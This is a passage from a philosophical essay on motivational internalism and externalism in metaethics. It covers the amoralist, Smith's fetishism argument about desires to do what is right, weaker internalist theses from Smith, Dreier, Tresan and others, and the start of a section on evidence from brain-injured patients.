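Lenman also imagines aliens who never eat but study a property that happens to belong to all and only delicious foods. The aliens would not be judging anything delicious, because they have no such concept. This seems right about the aliens, who have never heard of deliciousness and come across the property by accident. But the amoralist learned the word "wrong" from the same people as everyone else, and she intends to use it for what they are talking about.

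The amoralist also does more with a moral word than apply it to the correct acts, which begins to answer Lenman's challenge. She draws conclusions from her moral judgments, gives reasons for them and withdraws them when the reasons turn out to be bad. Someone without the beliefs would do none of this. An internalist can still deny that this amounts to moral judgment, but not that her beliefs make a difference to her.

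### Reliable use and understanding

Bromwich, who defends internalism, argues that the cases persuade us because the amoralist seems to understand what she is saying, and that our only evidence for this is that she applies moral words to the right things. Externalists therefore assume that anyone who can do this understands the words. Bromwich tests the assumption with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man she calls Albert. He speaks fluent English and can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but after some thought he has concluded that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them. According to Bromwich, Albert applies "sofa" correctly but doesn't understand the concept. Because the example has nothing to do with morality, internalists can use it without assuming that internalism is true.

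Bromwich is right that a person can apply a word correctly without understanding it. But Albert's misunderstanding is obvious as soon as he talks about sofas, whereas an intelligent amoralist may say nothing odd about morality. Bromwich acknowledges this, and says she is using Albert to question the externalist's assumption, not to claim that amoralists have strange theories too.

The example also creates a difficulty for Bromwich's own view, because Albert has beliefs about sofas. If he didn't, he couldn't be mistaken about them, and Burge supposes he would admit his mistake if experiments showed he was wrong. So a person can make judgments about sofas while misunderstanding what sofas are. If the amoralist is like Albert, she makes moral judgments that she doesn't fully understand, and they don't motivate her. That alone would refute the simple internalism Bromwich wants to defend. She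 asks externalists to describe someone whose understanding is flawless, because any misunderstanding could explain the missing motivation. This demand would be fair if her internalism applied only to people who fully understand their moral judgments, but she defends a stronger claim.

The second assumption Bromwich identifies is that internalists can't explain why a lack of motivation shows a lack of moral judgment without repeating their own view. She points out that they can appeal to theories that don't follow from internalism. An expressivist can say that moral judgments are desire-like states, and an anti-Humean can say that they are beliefs of a kind that motivate by themselves. This is correct, but it matters why someone accepts the theory. Philosophers often argue for expressivism by starting from internalism and the Humean theory of motivation. Anyone persuaded by that argument can't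 use expressivism to defend internalism unless they have another reason to accept it, for instance that it gives the best account of moral disagreement.

### Who has to prove what

Smith thought the colour analogy showed that the two sides had reached an impasse. Svavarsdóttir tried to get past it by arguing that internalists must justify their claim that the externalist's explanation of Patrick is incoherent.

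Johnson objected that scientists judge hypotheses by how well they explain patterns, not single events. If internalism fits the general pattern of moral judgment and motivation, one exceptional case shouldn't make us reconsider externalism. Svavarsdóttir replied that people do investigate single events, such as a mysterious death or the collapse of a bridge. She agreed that an explanation is better if it also helps explain other things. But fitting the general pattern could at most make the internalist's explanation of Patrick more likely, and it wouldn't make the externalist's explanation incoherent.

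Galvão argues for the same conclusion from a principle he describes as Leibnizian, that anyone who says something is conceptually impossible has to give a reason, and until they do, we are justified in believing it is possible. This seems too generous as a general rule. Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, so nobody has shown that a counterexample is impossible. Yet we aren't justified in believing that one is possible, because in mathematics a possible counterexample would be an actual one. If nobody has found a contradiction in the description of the amoralist, that is a good reason to keep an open mind but only a weak reason to believe she is possible.

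Bromwich thinks Svavarsdóttir's result depends on using Patrick as the example. She gives him a twin sister, Patricia, who also agrees that she ought to help the stranger, and then helps. The internalist can allow either that Patricia's judgment guaranteed her motivation or that she also had a separate desire to be moral. The externalist has to exclude the first explanation, so this time he has the burden of proof.

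The two cases are less alike than Bromwich suggests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Russ Shafer-Landau is an externalist who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but don't always. He can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her without the help of any desire. He denies only that it had to move her, and an observer couldn't tell whether it had to.

*Svavarsdóttir's Burden* also concludes that the two sides have an equal burden, once we distinguish the conceptual parts of their explanations from the empirical parts. An externalist who says that Patrick judges sincerely and has no motivation is making a claim about Patrick's psychology, but also assuming that the combination is coherent. The externalist should give a reason for that assumption, and the internalist should give a reason for rejecting it. The paper recommends accepting neither view, which avoids the burden.

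So Svavarsdóttir's argument doesn't make externalism the default. It is more effective against her main target, the practice of testing theories of moral judgment against internalism before anyone has defended internalism.

### Reasons both sides could accept

Internalists and externalists accuse each other of begging the question. Lenman says that externalists do so when they insist that the amoralist is conceivable, because she is conceivable only if externalism is true. But every counterexample is possible only if the theory it contradicts is false, so this alone doesn't make the accusation fair. Someone who reports a black swan doesn't beg the question against the theory that all swans are white unless his only reason for calling the bird a swan is that he already rejects the theory. Externalists therefore need evidence that the amoralist makes moral judgments other than their own view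 that motivation is unnecessary, and internalists need evidence that she doesn't other than the fact that she is unmoved.

A test of moral understanding that does not mention motivation could provide such evidence. Johnson complained that Svavarsdóttir reports Patrick's agreement with Virginia without giving the conversation, and that we can't tell whether the story is coherent until we know the details. John Skorupski (2001), another commentator on her paper, suggests filling in some of them by asking whether Patrick thinks he deserves blame for doing nothing. If Patrick says that he has a duty to help but wouldn't be to blame for not helping, we may begin to doubt whether he knows what a duty is.

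Suppose Patrick agrees that he is blameworthy. Skorupski thinks he should then also agree that he has most reason to help, since it isn't reasonable to blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. If Patrick accepts this too and is still unmoved, he seems to understand the concepts involved. If he rejects it, Skorupski thinks it unclear whether he understands blame. Svavarsdóttir doubts that either step is a conceptual truth. She asks whether someone couldn't coherently think that blame is always unreasonable and still believe that people have duties. Her doubt seems justified, and if it is, a wrong answer from Patrick wouldn't prove that he lacks moral concepts. The right answers would still be evidence that he has them, and an internalist could accept the test without first conceding anything. Skorupski, who thinks that moral judgments often motivate on their own, regards Patrick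 as a convincing counterexample to internalism.

An internalist can still say that Patrick has learned to give the right answers without making any moral judgments. If she would say this however well he answers, more cases like his won't change her mind, and the dispute about the cases does end in a standoff. But she is then relying on a theory of what moral judgment is, and we can ask what else that theory explains. Smith accepted that this is a fair question and tried to answer it with a fact that externalists also accept: when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too.

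## Why people's motives usually follow their moral judgments

Suppose a woman regularly joins a protest outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong, and after a long argument a friend convinces her that it is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to illustrate Smith's point that people's motives usually change when their moral judgments do. Anyone who knew her would expect her to stop going, and nobody would think her friend also had to make her want to stay at home.

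Smith claimed that moral judgment and motivation are reliably connected only in people who are good and strong-willed, so his claim doesn't cover people who are depressed, weak-willed or not much interested in morality. Copp doubted that moral motivation is as regular as philosophers suppose, and Svavarsdóttir thought it obvious that moral judgments affect some people far more than others. Faraci and McPherson say that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated. Smith can say that these people are not both good and strong-willed, at least where animals are concerned. But if he has to say this often, the reliable connection holds for fewer people than it first seemed to.

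### The voter who changes parties

In Smith's main example, a man has always voted for the libertarian party and thought it right to do so. A friend persuades him on moral grounds that he should vote for the social democrats instead, and he comes to want to do so. Smith intends this to be a change in the man's most fundamental values, not just in what he knows about the two parties' policies.

An internalist can say that the new judgment brought the new motive with it, or, in Smith's version, that it does so in anyone who is practically rational. An externalist has to find a desire that connects the two. If the man has always wanted to do whatever is right, and now believes that voting for the social democrats is right, that would explain why he wants to vote for them. His old desire to vote libertarian can't explain the change, since by itself it would keep him voting as before.

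The phrase "a desire to do what is right" can mean two things. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, illustrates this with Quine's example of someone who says "I want a sloop". If any sloop would satisfy him, philosophers call his desire *de dicto*. If he wants one particular sloop, they call it *de re*. A woman with a de dicto desire to do what is right wants to do whatever turns out to be right. If her desire is de re, she wants to do something that she also believes is right, such as sparing a friend's feelings, but its being right is not part of what she wants.

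The externalist's explanation of the voter depends on the de dicto desire, and Smith thought this refuted the explanation.

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too.
2. If externalism is true, only a de dicto desire to do what is right can explain this.
3. In that case, a good person's concern for honesty, or for her friends, derives from her desire to do what is right.
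4. But good people care about these things directly, and caring about them only because it is right to would be "a fetish or moral vice".
5. So externalism misdescribes good people.

Smith supported step 4 with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right, he has what Williams called "one thought too many". His wife would presumably be hurt to learn that this was his only reason.

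### Wanting to do right and caring about people

Most people will agree with Smith about the husband, but Lillehammer points out that the husband has not changed his mind about anything. The example shows that a good man's love for his wife should not depend on his moral opinions, whereas the argument began with people whose opinions change. An externalist needs the de dicto desire only to explain why people's motives change when their moral opinions do. She can say that the husband loved his wife long before he had any view about whom he should rescue, and that he also wants to do what is right.

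Copp (1997) argued in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that Smith had not shown that people unmoved by their moral judgments must be irrational. He also saw nothing fetishistic in wanting to do right while caring directly about other people. Svavarsdóttir, another of Smith's critics, thought that a good person's desire to be moral is a general concern to do what is valuable or required, which includes being fair, honest and kind. It need not be the person's only basic desire, and she need not think "this is the right thing to do" whenever she comforts someone.

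Smith could retreat to the narrower claim that, even if the voter loves his wife directly, his new concern for the social democrats' aims seems to derive from his desire to do right. Svavarsdóttir accepted that such a concern may begin this way but thought that it could become independent of that desire. Parents might teach a child to be polite to strangers because it is right, and years later she may care about strangers' feelings without thinking about morality. So the externalist only has to say that the voter's new concern is indirect at first.

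Being moved at first only by a desire to do right is hardly a vice. Lillehammer describes a man who has always thought that morality demands little of him and then becomes convinced that he must sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. It might be admirable if he eventually came to want this for its own sake, but it would be strange to accuse him of a fetish because he doesn't at first. Smith's argument therefore fails at step 3, since externalism doesn't imply that all of a good person's moral concerns derive from her desire to do right, or that any of them must remain derivative.

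### Explanations without the de dicto desire

Some externalists also reject step 2. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, imagines a woman who thinks it right not to give money to beggars because she believes they would spend it on drugs. She learns that they wouldn't, decides that she should give, and finds that she wants to. This may be because she has always wanted to help people in need and now believes that giving would help. This desire is de re because its object is helping people, which she also happens to think right.

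Many everyday changes of mind are probably like this, but the voter's is different, because he has changed his view of what makes actions right. Strandberg extends his explanation to such cases by supposing that the person already wants what she now thinks matters. Someone who gives up egoism, for example, may already have some inclination to help others. This is plausible, and her sympathy may even have helped change her mind. But Strandberg admits that it won't be true of everyone. If an argument convinces someone that he has duties to people he has never cared about, existing sympathy can't explain why he begins to act on those duties.

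Faraci and McPherson suggest that a patchwork of ordinary motives connects people's judgments with their behaviour. Most good people are kind and prudent, respect others, and want to be able to justify what they do, and these motives usually favour the acts they think right. The patchwork also explains the would-be vegans, who find it hard to feel anything about distant animals or to see drinking milk as wrong. This account convincingly explains why most people's motives usually agree with their judgments. But if it is right, people's motives will fail to change whenever their moral opinions change much more than their sympathies, and Smith's good and strong-willed person is supposed to be an exception.

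Copp also suggested that a good person may simply be disposed to want, directly and at once, whatever she comes to believe is right. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco 2025) describes how James Dreier developed this into a model of a "morally suggestible" person, whose new desires are not means to anything else. Dreier found that the model fails when she is uncertain, presumably because she has not yet formed the belief that would trigger the new desire. He preferred a model in which she has a second-order desire, a desire to desire what is right. This would cause her to care about the poor, for example, for their own sake.

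Smith would call this second-order desire equally self-absorbed. Dreier replied that nobody could reasonably object to someone who wants to be moved by the features that make acts right, and he seems right. But the content of her second-order desire still includes rightness. The externalist can often avoid appealing to a desire with that content, but not easily in cases of fundamental moral change or uncertainty. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, which defends a form of externalism that treats moral properties as natural properties, concedes that a virtuous person needs a direct desire to do whatever turns out to be right. So it matters whether anything is wrong with having such a desire.

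### When the desire is useful

Lillehammer imagines a woman at a party who has grown tired of her husband and is tempted to have an affair. She judges that an affair would be wrong because it would hurt him, but for the moment she doesn't care about his feelings. She does care about doing what is right, so she goes home. It would be better if she still cared about her husband, but her desire to do right is not a fault. Jonas Olson called such a desire a "safety device" for times when a good person's direct concerns fail.

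The desire to do what is right can also be the better motive. In another of Lillehammer's cases, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and knows the boy will be executed if he tells the police. He believes that he ought to tell them, and does. Most people would think worse of him if he wanted to tell them for its own sake, and not just because it was right, yet Smith's account of goodness seems to imply that he should.

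Bosco gives two further examples. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors to tell her what that is. She doesn't care about vitamin K as such, which is good, because leafy vegetables rich in it can be bad for someone taking the drug warfarin. Nobody would call Haley a fetishist. But the comparison with morality is imperfect, because it is reasonable to want healthy food only as a means to health, whereas we expect a good person to value her friends for themselves. Bosco's other example avoids this difficulty. Sean, a version of Smith's voter, would be better off financially under the libertarians, but he votes for the social democrats because he thinks it is right and that this matters more than his money. Smith could say that a better man would have been thinking of the poor, but Sean's motive is clearly not a vice.

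Nomy Arpaly's work on moral praise gives Smith some support. She holds that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Someone with terrible moral opinions may have a strong desire to do right and do more harm because of it. How useful the desire is depends on how good the person's moral judgments are. This is a good reason to want people to have other concerns too, but those concerns can lapse, as the woman's concern for her husband's feelings did.

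### Wanting to find out what is right

Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, argues that a person who does not yet know what is right especially needs the desire to do what is right. He defines "pure moral motivation" as a desire to do what is right as such, and for its own sake rather than to avoid punishment or please God. His main example is Delilah, a factory farm owner who knows everything about how the animals live and how the farm affects the environment and the economy, but has no settled view about whether running it is wrong. She decides to spend time working it out.

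This seems rational, and Lerner asks what desire could explain it. If Delilah wanted only to spare the animals, or only to make money, she would already know what to do, since she has all the facts. She must want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Lerner adds that when someone chooses rationally, the desire behind the choice is rational too, so pure moral motivation can be rational.

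People in Delilah's position usually think they could discover that they ought to give up the thing they most want. This counts against the objection that Delilah wants several things, such as money and the animals' welfare, and is only trying to decide which she wants more. Lerner says it would be rational for Delilah to deliberate even if she knew that the answer would probably stop her getting rich.

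In Lerner's other example, Painfree has never felt pain and thinks it would be fun to torture some puppies. A moral expert he trusts tells him that an experience called pain bears on whether this would be right, but a bus hits the expert before he can explain how. Painfree then lets the village sadist show him what pain is like. This example is more convincing in one respect, because Painfree has no idea what pain is and so can't be acting from a direct concern about it. Lerner thinks people are often in a similar position. Someone who has never been to war, for example, may defer to veterans about how to treat prisoners. A person who cared only about the particular things she already understood would have no moral reason to ask them.

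These cases undermine step 4, but they are not an argument for externalism, since an internalist can agree that good people want to do what is right as such.

### What internalists have to explain

An internalist who agrees must also say what this desire is. Lerner thinks this is especially hard for expressivists, or at least for those who deny that moral concepts stand for real properties. On their view, Delilah can't literally want her acts to have the property of being right. They might say instead that she wants to inquire into morality for its own sake, but that seems an odd desire. Or they might say that she just has a tendency to inquire. This would explain her behaviour, but Lerner thinks a person can't have reasons for a bare tendency, so it wouldn't explain why she is rational. He doesn't think the puzzle is easy for other theories either, including the realist theories that most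 externalists hold, so it gives neither side a clear advantage.

Smith's own explanation may also face the fetishism objection. He holds that the desire a rational person gains from a new moral judgment is direct. Strandberg notes that Alexander Miller disputed this, and that if Miller is right, Smith's argument also applies to his own view. Miller also questioned how much internalism explains. An internalist who says only that motives follow moral judgments because this is part of the concept of a moral judgment has not told us much about the voter. Externalists could give an equally brief answer. Lillehammer says they may treat it as part of what "good and strong-willed" means that such people's motives follow their judgments. But a definition of this kind only settles whom to call good and strong-willed, and doesn't explain what happened in the voter's mind after the conversation.

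Lillehammer also turned the charge of fetishism against Smith. If it is always irrational not to be moved by one's moral judgments, it is irrational even when those judgments are very bad. Someone might come to believe that morality requires killing disabled babies. Lillehammer denies that he would be irrational if he had no motivation to do it, and thinks that a person whose motives followed his moral judgments whatever they were would himself have a fetish. Smith could reply that the man is irrational and that everyone should be glad of it, since an incoherent person sometimes behaves better than a coherent one. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about rationality, but it makes it harder for Smith to treat the reliable connection between judgment and motive as simply a mark of goodness, because the connection is only as good as the judgments involved.

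In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds his main claim, that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected in some way. But he now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined, and he no longer believes that philosophers who analyse moral concepts differently must be mistaken about the concepts they use. The fetishism argument relied on common sense to show that a desire to do right as such is a vice. If common sense varies, that is another reason to doubt step 4.

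### An agent without the linking desire

If the argument fails, externalists can explain the reliable connection by saying that good people have a state that links their judgments to their motives, which may be a desire to do right, Dreier's second-order desire or Copp's disposition. *Normative Judgments, Motivation and Evolution* suggests why such a state would be useful. A person who needs food, water, sleep and safety can't have them all at once, so she has to judge what to do first, and her judgment is of little use unless she is motivated to follow it. An internalist could accept this, but it helps the externalist explain why a link that isn't necessary might still be very common.

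A person who lacked this link would not be a counterexample to the fact Smith started from, because that fact concerns only good people. She might also behave well. She might love her family, enjoy being honest and dislike cruelty, and so want to do most of what she thought right. As long as her moral opinions stayed the same, she could be very hard to distinguish from a good person.

The difference would appear when the amoralist changed her mind. If she were the voter, she could accept her friend's argument that voting libertarian was wrong and still vote libertarian because she wanted what the party offered. She would change her vote only if her new view happened to match something else she cared about. She would also have less reason than Delilah to think about an unresolved moral question. She might do so out of curiosity, for money, or, as Lerner suggests, to predict what virtuous people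 would do and take advantage of them. She could then reach the right answer, but it would not give her a new motive to act on it.

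## Weaker versions of internalism

An internalist can accept that some amoralists are possible and still hold that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation, but she has to restrict her claim. Björklund and colleagues give the usual restriction: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it, provided that she meets some condition, such as being rational or psychologically normal. Other internalists connect moral judgment to motivation in the person's past or in her community.

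Some philosophers think this retreat is unnecessary. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, argues that an externalist must produce someone who understands moral concepts, judges sincerely and has no motivation at all, and that no known clinical case clearly meets all three conditions. A depressed man who stays in bed may still have a slight inclination to get up and help, and no current test could rule this out. Milevski is right to warn against reading too much into behaviour, but the argument protects simple internalism only from actual cases, and simple internalism is also a claim about possible ones. As Milevski acknowledges, philosophers once thought it true by definition that pain is unpleasant. Then neurologists described pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but are completely indifferent to it.

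Simple internalism and the Humean theory together give expressivists an argument that moral judgments can't just be beliefs. Faraci and McPherson explain that this argument fails if a moral judgment can occur without motivation. Expressivists can still accept a weaker version of internalism, because a desire-like state doesn't have to motivate on every occasion, just as a vase remains fragile while safely packed in a box. But they then need another reason to think that moral judgments are desire-like.

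### Motivated or irrational

Smith holds that, necessarily, a person who judges it right for her to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

On his analysis, a woman who judges it right to give to famine relief believes that she would want to give if she were fully rational. If she has no desire to give, her desires conflict with her own opinion of what they should be, so her critics can fault her without appealing to a standard she rejects. Faraci and McPherson compare her to someone who thinks the evidence strongly supports a conclusion but doesn't adjust his beliefs to match.

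The thesis deals well with depression, because a depressed person also struggles to do what he thinks would make him feel better. His judgments in general no longer reliably motivate him, and this looks like a failure of rationality whatever one thinks about morality.

The main objection is that a person may not think of right acts as acts she would want to do if she were rational. Wallace's Patrick, for example, agrees that he has an obligation but denies that it gives him any reason to act. Even if Smith's analysis is correct, people can fail to notice that it is. Similarly, someone who believes that a glass contains water but denies that it contains H2O is mistaken about chemistry but hasn't contradicted herself. Smith can reply that his analysis, unlike a chemical discovery, only makes explicit what people already mean by "right". That reply is weaker now that Smith allows for more diversity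 in ordinary moral thinking, because his thesis may not be true of people who use a different concept.

Nick Zangwill raises a different objection, which Sharadin (2015) summarises in *Motivational Internalism*, a review of a collection of essays. Mercenaries seem to know what morality demands of them and not to care. Zangwill thinks a difference in desire explains this better than a difference in rationality, and this does seem to be the better explanation of what they do. But Smith can agree that mercenaries lack a desire other people have. He also claims that they are irrational to lack it, given what they believe, and a good psychological explanation of their behaviour doesn't settle whether that is true.

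### Intelligence and practical rationality

A highly intelligent agent can be irrational in Smith's sense, even though the word "irrational" suggests someone who reasons badly. The rationality in Smith's thesis is a match between what a person wants and what she judges she would want if fully rational. Someone can be good at drawing conclusions, noticing inconsistencies and working out how to achieve things, and still lack that match. A statistician might calculate her risk of lung cancer perfectly, conclude that she ought to stop smoking, and feel no inclination to stop.

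A good enough reasoner would probably notice the mismatch, but she wouldn't necessarily correct it. She could conclude that she isn't fully rational, since she would want to help if she were, and she doesn't. That conclusion is only another belief, though. To remove the mismatch she has to acquire the desire or give up the judgment, and if the judgment is correct, an intelligent person will tend to keep it. On Smith's own Humean view the belief and the desire are distinct, so the belief doesn't guarantee the desire. Smith can say that a rational person also has a disposition to bring her desires into line with beliefs of this kind. But the indifferent woman lacks that disposition, and she won't acquire it by drawing further conclusions.

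Intelligence and practical rationality are not completely independent, however. An agent who was never motivated by her judgments about what to do could not carry out a plan, and we would hesitate to call her highly intelligent in practical matters. But carrying out plans requires only acting on judgments about how to get what one already wants, and the indifferent woman may do this better than most people. Her incoherence, unlike the depressed person's, is confined to her moral judgments, and it need not make her less successful at pursuing her other aims.

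Even a very coherent person may lack moral desires. Smith thinks a person's desires are open to criticism if her desire for the means is out of proportion to her desire for the end and her confidence that the means will work, or if her desires are not suitably general and unified. But he accepts that people whose desires seem to meet these standards can want very different things. In *The Moral Problem* he therefore added that rational desires must be ones on which everyone would converge if their desires were beyond criticism. He now thinks the book's account of what makes basic desires open to criticism was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

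Without some such addition, a highly intelligent person with unusual but coherent desires can meet all the other standards. She is still practically irrational in the sense that Smith's thesis requires if she has no desire to help despite believing that her fully rational self would want to. Calling her irrational in this sense does not imply that she is mistaken about morality or the facts.

### Normal conditions

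Dreier claims that, necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then in normal conditions she is motivated to do it.

He noticed that the convincing amoralists, such as Stocker's politician, are exceptions to a normal pattern. Faraci and McPherson contrast people who have lost their motivation, such as the depressed woman, with someone who grows up without any ethical concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns to follow conversations about what people "ought" to do, but he is never motivated to do what he says he ought to. We are more tempted to say of him than of her that he is only reporting what other people think. If moral judgment requires some normal connection to motivation, that would explain the difference, because she once had the connection and he never did.

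"Normal" here does not mean "usual". If an epidemic of depression affected most of the population, its victims would still be in an abnormal state. Dreier's thesis has an advantage over Smith's because he doesn't have to find anything incoherent in a cheerful amoralist. He only has to say that her condition departs from the normal one.

The main objection is that it is unclear what makes a condition normal. The newcomer's case shows why this matters. According to Björklund and colleagues, Dreier thinks an unmotivated person can make moral judgments if she was once motivated by them, or if her judgments are connected to a practice in which such judgments often motivate people. The newcomer learned his moral words from people who care about morality, so he seems to qualify in the second way. Anyone who denies that he makes moral judgments needs a stricter thesis than Dreier's, on which normality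 depends on the person's own history.

### The threat of triviality

Smith's thesis would be empty if being practically rational simply included being motivated by one's moral judgments. It would then imply only that people are motivated by their moral judgments unless they aren't, which no externalist denies. Similarly, it is true that anyone who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella, unless she is not disposed to take umbrellas when she thinks it is raining, but we learn nothing from this about beliefs about rain. Dreier's thesis would be empty in the same way if "normal" meant "such that moral judgments motivate".

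Faraci and McPherson think an internalist can avoid this problem by appealing to "structural" rationality, the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is structurally irrational, and we can see this without having any view about moral motivation. Calling someone incoherent for making a moral judgment without being motivated is therefore informative. But the claim could still be false, so the internalist has to explain why she is incoherent. Smith's explanation comes from his analysis of moral judgment, so he can avoid triviality only by relying on the part of his theory that Wallace's Patrick calls into question.

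Defining "normal" independently is harder. Some internalists say that moral judgments have the function of producing action, much as the heart has the function of pumping blood. A judgment that fails to motivate can then still be a moral judgment, just as a heart that has stopped is still a heart. In an essay that Sharadin summarises, John Mumm proposes that moral judgments have the social function of helping people coordinate their actions and feelings by expressing attitudes such as blame and guilt. An amoralist's judgments don't do this, so Mumm regards them as genuine but second-class.

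These claims about function are substantive because they concern why people make moral judgments at all, but an externalist could accept most of them. She already thinks that people talk about right and wrong largely to influence what they and others do. She can agree that an amoralist's judgments are useless for that purpose and still count them as moral judgments, just as a warning nobody reads is still a warning.

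Kate Manne's condition has a similar difficulty. She holds that a person's judgment about what she ought to do will motivate her if she takes the practical stance towards herself that is fitting for such judgments. If taking this stance includes being ready to act on the judgment, the thesis is trivial again. If it requires less, such as accepting that other people may blame her, an indifferent person might be able to take it.

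Internalists also want their condition to cover every convincing amoralist. The more kinds of exception they admit, the harder it is to say what the exceptions have in common apart from a lack of motivation.

### A society of the indifferent

The community version avoids the problem of defining a condition for individuals. On this version, there could not be a community whose members made moral judgments but had never, in general, been motivated by them. A stronger version requires the members to be generally motivated now, so it rules out a community that still makes moral judgments but no longer cares about morality. Tresan (2008), in *Metaethical Internalism*, quotes Simon Blackburn's summary of the view's appeal: "externalists can have individual cases, but internalism wins the war".

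The best argument for the community version is that people react differently to one amoralist than to a whole society of them. This version explains why we might find Patrick believable but still doubt that the inhabitants of Lenman's planet Amorality are talking about morality.

But the reaction to the society may have another explanation. Faraci and McPherson point out that if ethical facts concern matters such as prudence and cooperation, people will normally develop words for them only because they care about those matters. To imagine the society, we have to suppose that it functions even though its members don't care about cooperation, and that they developed a vocabulary for discussing cooperation anyway. This is so strange that our doubts about it may not be evidence about the nature of moral judgment. Some externalists say they can imagine amoralists without any background of motivated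 people. Matthew Bedke replies that they tacitly assume such a background, a claim that is difficult to prove or disprove.

A less bizarre society is a harder case for the community version. Andrew Sneddon discusses people who do what they judge to be right, but solely for non-moral reasons. Gunnar Björnsson and Ragnar Francén Olinder suggest that this might be true of everyone. Suppose psychologists discovered that people had only ever kept their promises out of habit or a wish to be liked. It would be natural to conclude that morality had never motivated anyone, but much less natural to conclude that nobody had ever thought it wrong to break a promise. The community version can allow for this society if any motivation to do the right act is enough, but it then no longer requires the motivation to come from the moral judgment.

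Even if the thesis is true, it implies very little about any particular person. When the woman has just agreed that she ought to give to famine relief, we expect her to be motivated to give, and the thesis can't explain why. Philippa Foot, whose work in the 1970s was externalist, thought it was part of the meaning of moral terms that people in general use them to teach conduct. She added that this implies nothing about what any individual user must feel or do.

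### Beliefs that count as moral

Tresan's own version depends on a distinction between two sentences. "Necessarily, parents have children" is true, because nobody counts as a parent without having a child. "Parents necessarily have children" is false, because everyone who is now a parent could have remained childless. Philosophers call the necessity in the first sentence *de dicto*, because it applies to the whole sentence. (The term has a different use when applied to the desire to do what is right.) Björklund and colleagues give the example of planets. If a body counts as a planet only when it orbits a star, then necessarily all planets orbit stars, though nothing in the body's nature makes it do so.

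Tresan holds that, necessarily, a belief counts as a moral belief only if it has the right connection to motivation. His examples include inspiring beliefs. If Joe gets out of bed cheerfully every morning because he believes that God loves him, his belief is inspiring. If it never moved him, it would not be inspiring, but it would still be the same belief, and inspiration is not part of it.

If moral beliefs are like this, the three claims in Smith's problem are consistent. There can be no moral judgment without motivation even if beliefs and desires are distinct, just as there are no parents without children although parents and children are distinct people. The traditional argument from internalism to expressivism assumes that the belief itself could not exist without motivation. Tresan thinks our reluctance to credit unmotivated people with moral beliefs doesn't support that assumption,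 because we would be equally reluctant if we were only following a rule about what to call "moral". This is the best argument for his thesis, and it at least shows that the traditional argument has a gap.

The thesis can also allow for individual amoralists. If a shopkeeper frames the first banknote she earned, it is still money because people use such notes to buy things. Similarly, an amoralist's belief may count as moral because beliefs like hers guide action in her community. Björklund and colleagues report that Tresan prefers this communal version.

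The main objection is that we don't usually identify beliefs in this way. Whether someone believes that it is raining doesn't depend on what she or her neighbours want. Tresan replies that some beliefs do seem to require attitudes, such as a belief that someone would express with an ethnic slur. It is hard to see how anyone could have had that belief if nobody had ever felt hostility towards the group. This is plausible, but a person without the hostility can still have the corresponding neutral belief about someone's nationality. If the members of an indifferent society can have a belief with the same content as our belief that cruelty is wrong, an externalist may not mind whether we call it a moral belief.

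*Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* objects that the thesis is incoherent if a normative judgment is defined as whatever state of mind a person must be in to say sincerely that she ought to do something. If that state has to include a motive, the judgment can't be a mere belief. But this conclusion follows from the definition, which Tresan can reject. He can say that a motive must accompany a normative judgment without being part of it, just as a parent must have a child but the child is not part of the parent.

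### Which amoralists each version allows

The table shows whether each thesis allows the agent to make moral judgments without being motivated by them. The clear-headed woman once cared about morality. She, the depressed woman and the woman indifferent from birth all live among people who care about it, but the members of the indifferent society have never lived among such people. The last column uses the communal form of Tresan's thesis.

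| Agent | Simple internalism | Smith | Dreier | Community version | Tresan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | No | Yes, if irrational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear-headed and indifferent | No | Only if irrational | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent from birth | No | Only if irrational | Yes, unless normality depends on her own history | Yes | Yes |
| A whole society of the indifferent | No | Only if all are irrational | No | No | No, though they may have beliefs with the same content |

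Smith's thesis is the only one in the table that allows the indifferent society, because it places no limit on how many people can be irrational at once. He would need a separate argument, such as his comparison with colour concepts, to show that these people don't make moral judgments. The last two columns are the same for every agent because the two theses differ only in how they explain the connection. If Tresan's thesis required motivation in each person who has the belief, it would exclude all four, as simple internalism does.

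All the weaker versions allow for the clear-headed amoralist, so an internalist who accepts one of them can't infer that a person is at all motivated to act on her moral judgments just because they are sincere. Smith's version permits the inference if we also know that she is practically rational, but we can't conclude that from her intelligence alone.

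## Evidence from psychopathy, brain injury and surveys of intuitions

Simple internalism rules out amoralists, so one real amoralist would refute it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that some neurological patients are amoralists. She argued that internalists who think that moral judgments are beliefs face a dilemma. They can weaken their thesis until no patient could count against it, but then it is too weak to be interesting. If they instead defend a substantive thesis, she argued, people with a particular brain injury show that it is false.

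### People whose conduct changed after a brain injury

The injury is to the ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex, low down at the front of the brain. The best-known patient is a man neurologists call EVR. At thirty-five he had a successful career, a happy marriage and two children. In 1975 surgeons removed a tumour, and with it part of this region on both sides of the brain. Afterwards he still did very well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could no longer keep a paid job, divorced twice and put money into a business that predictably went bankrupt.

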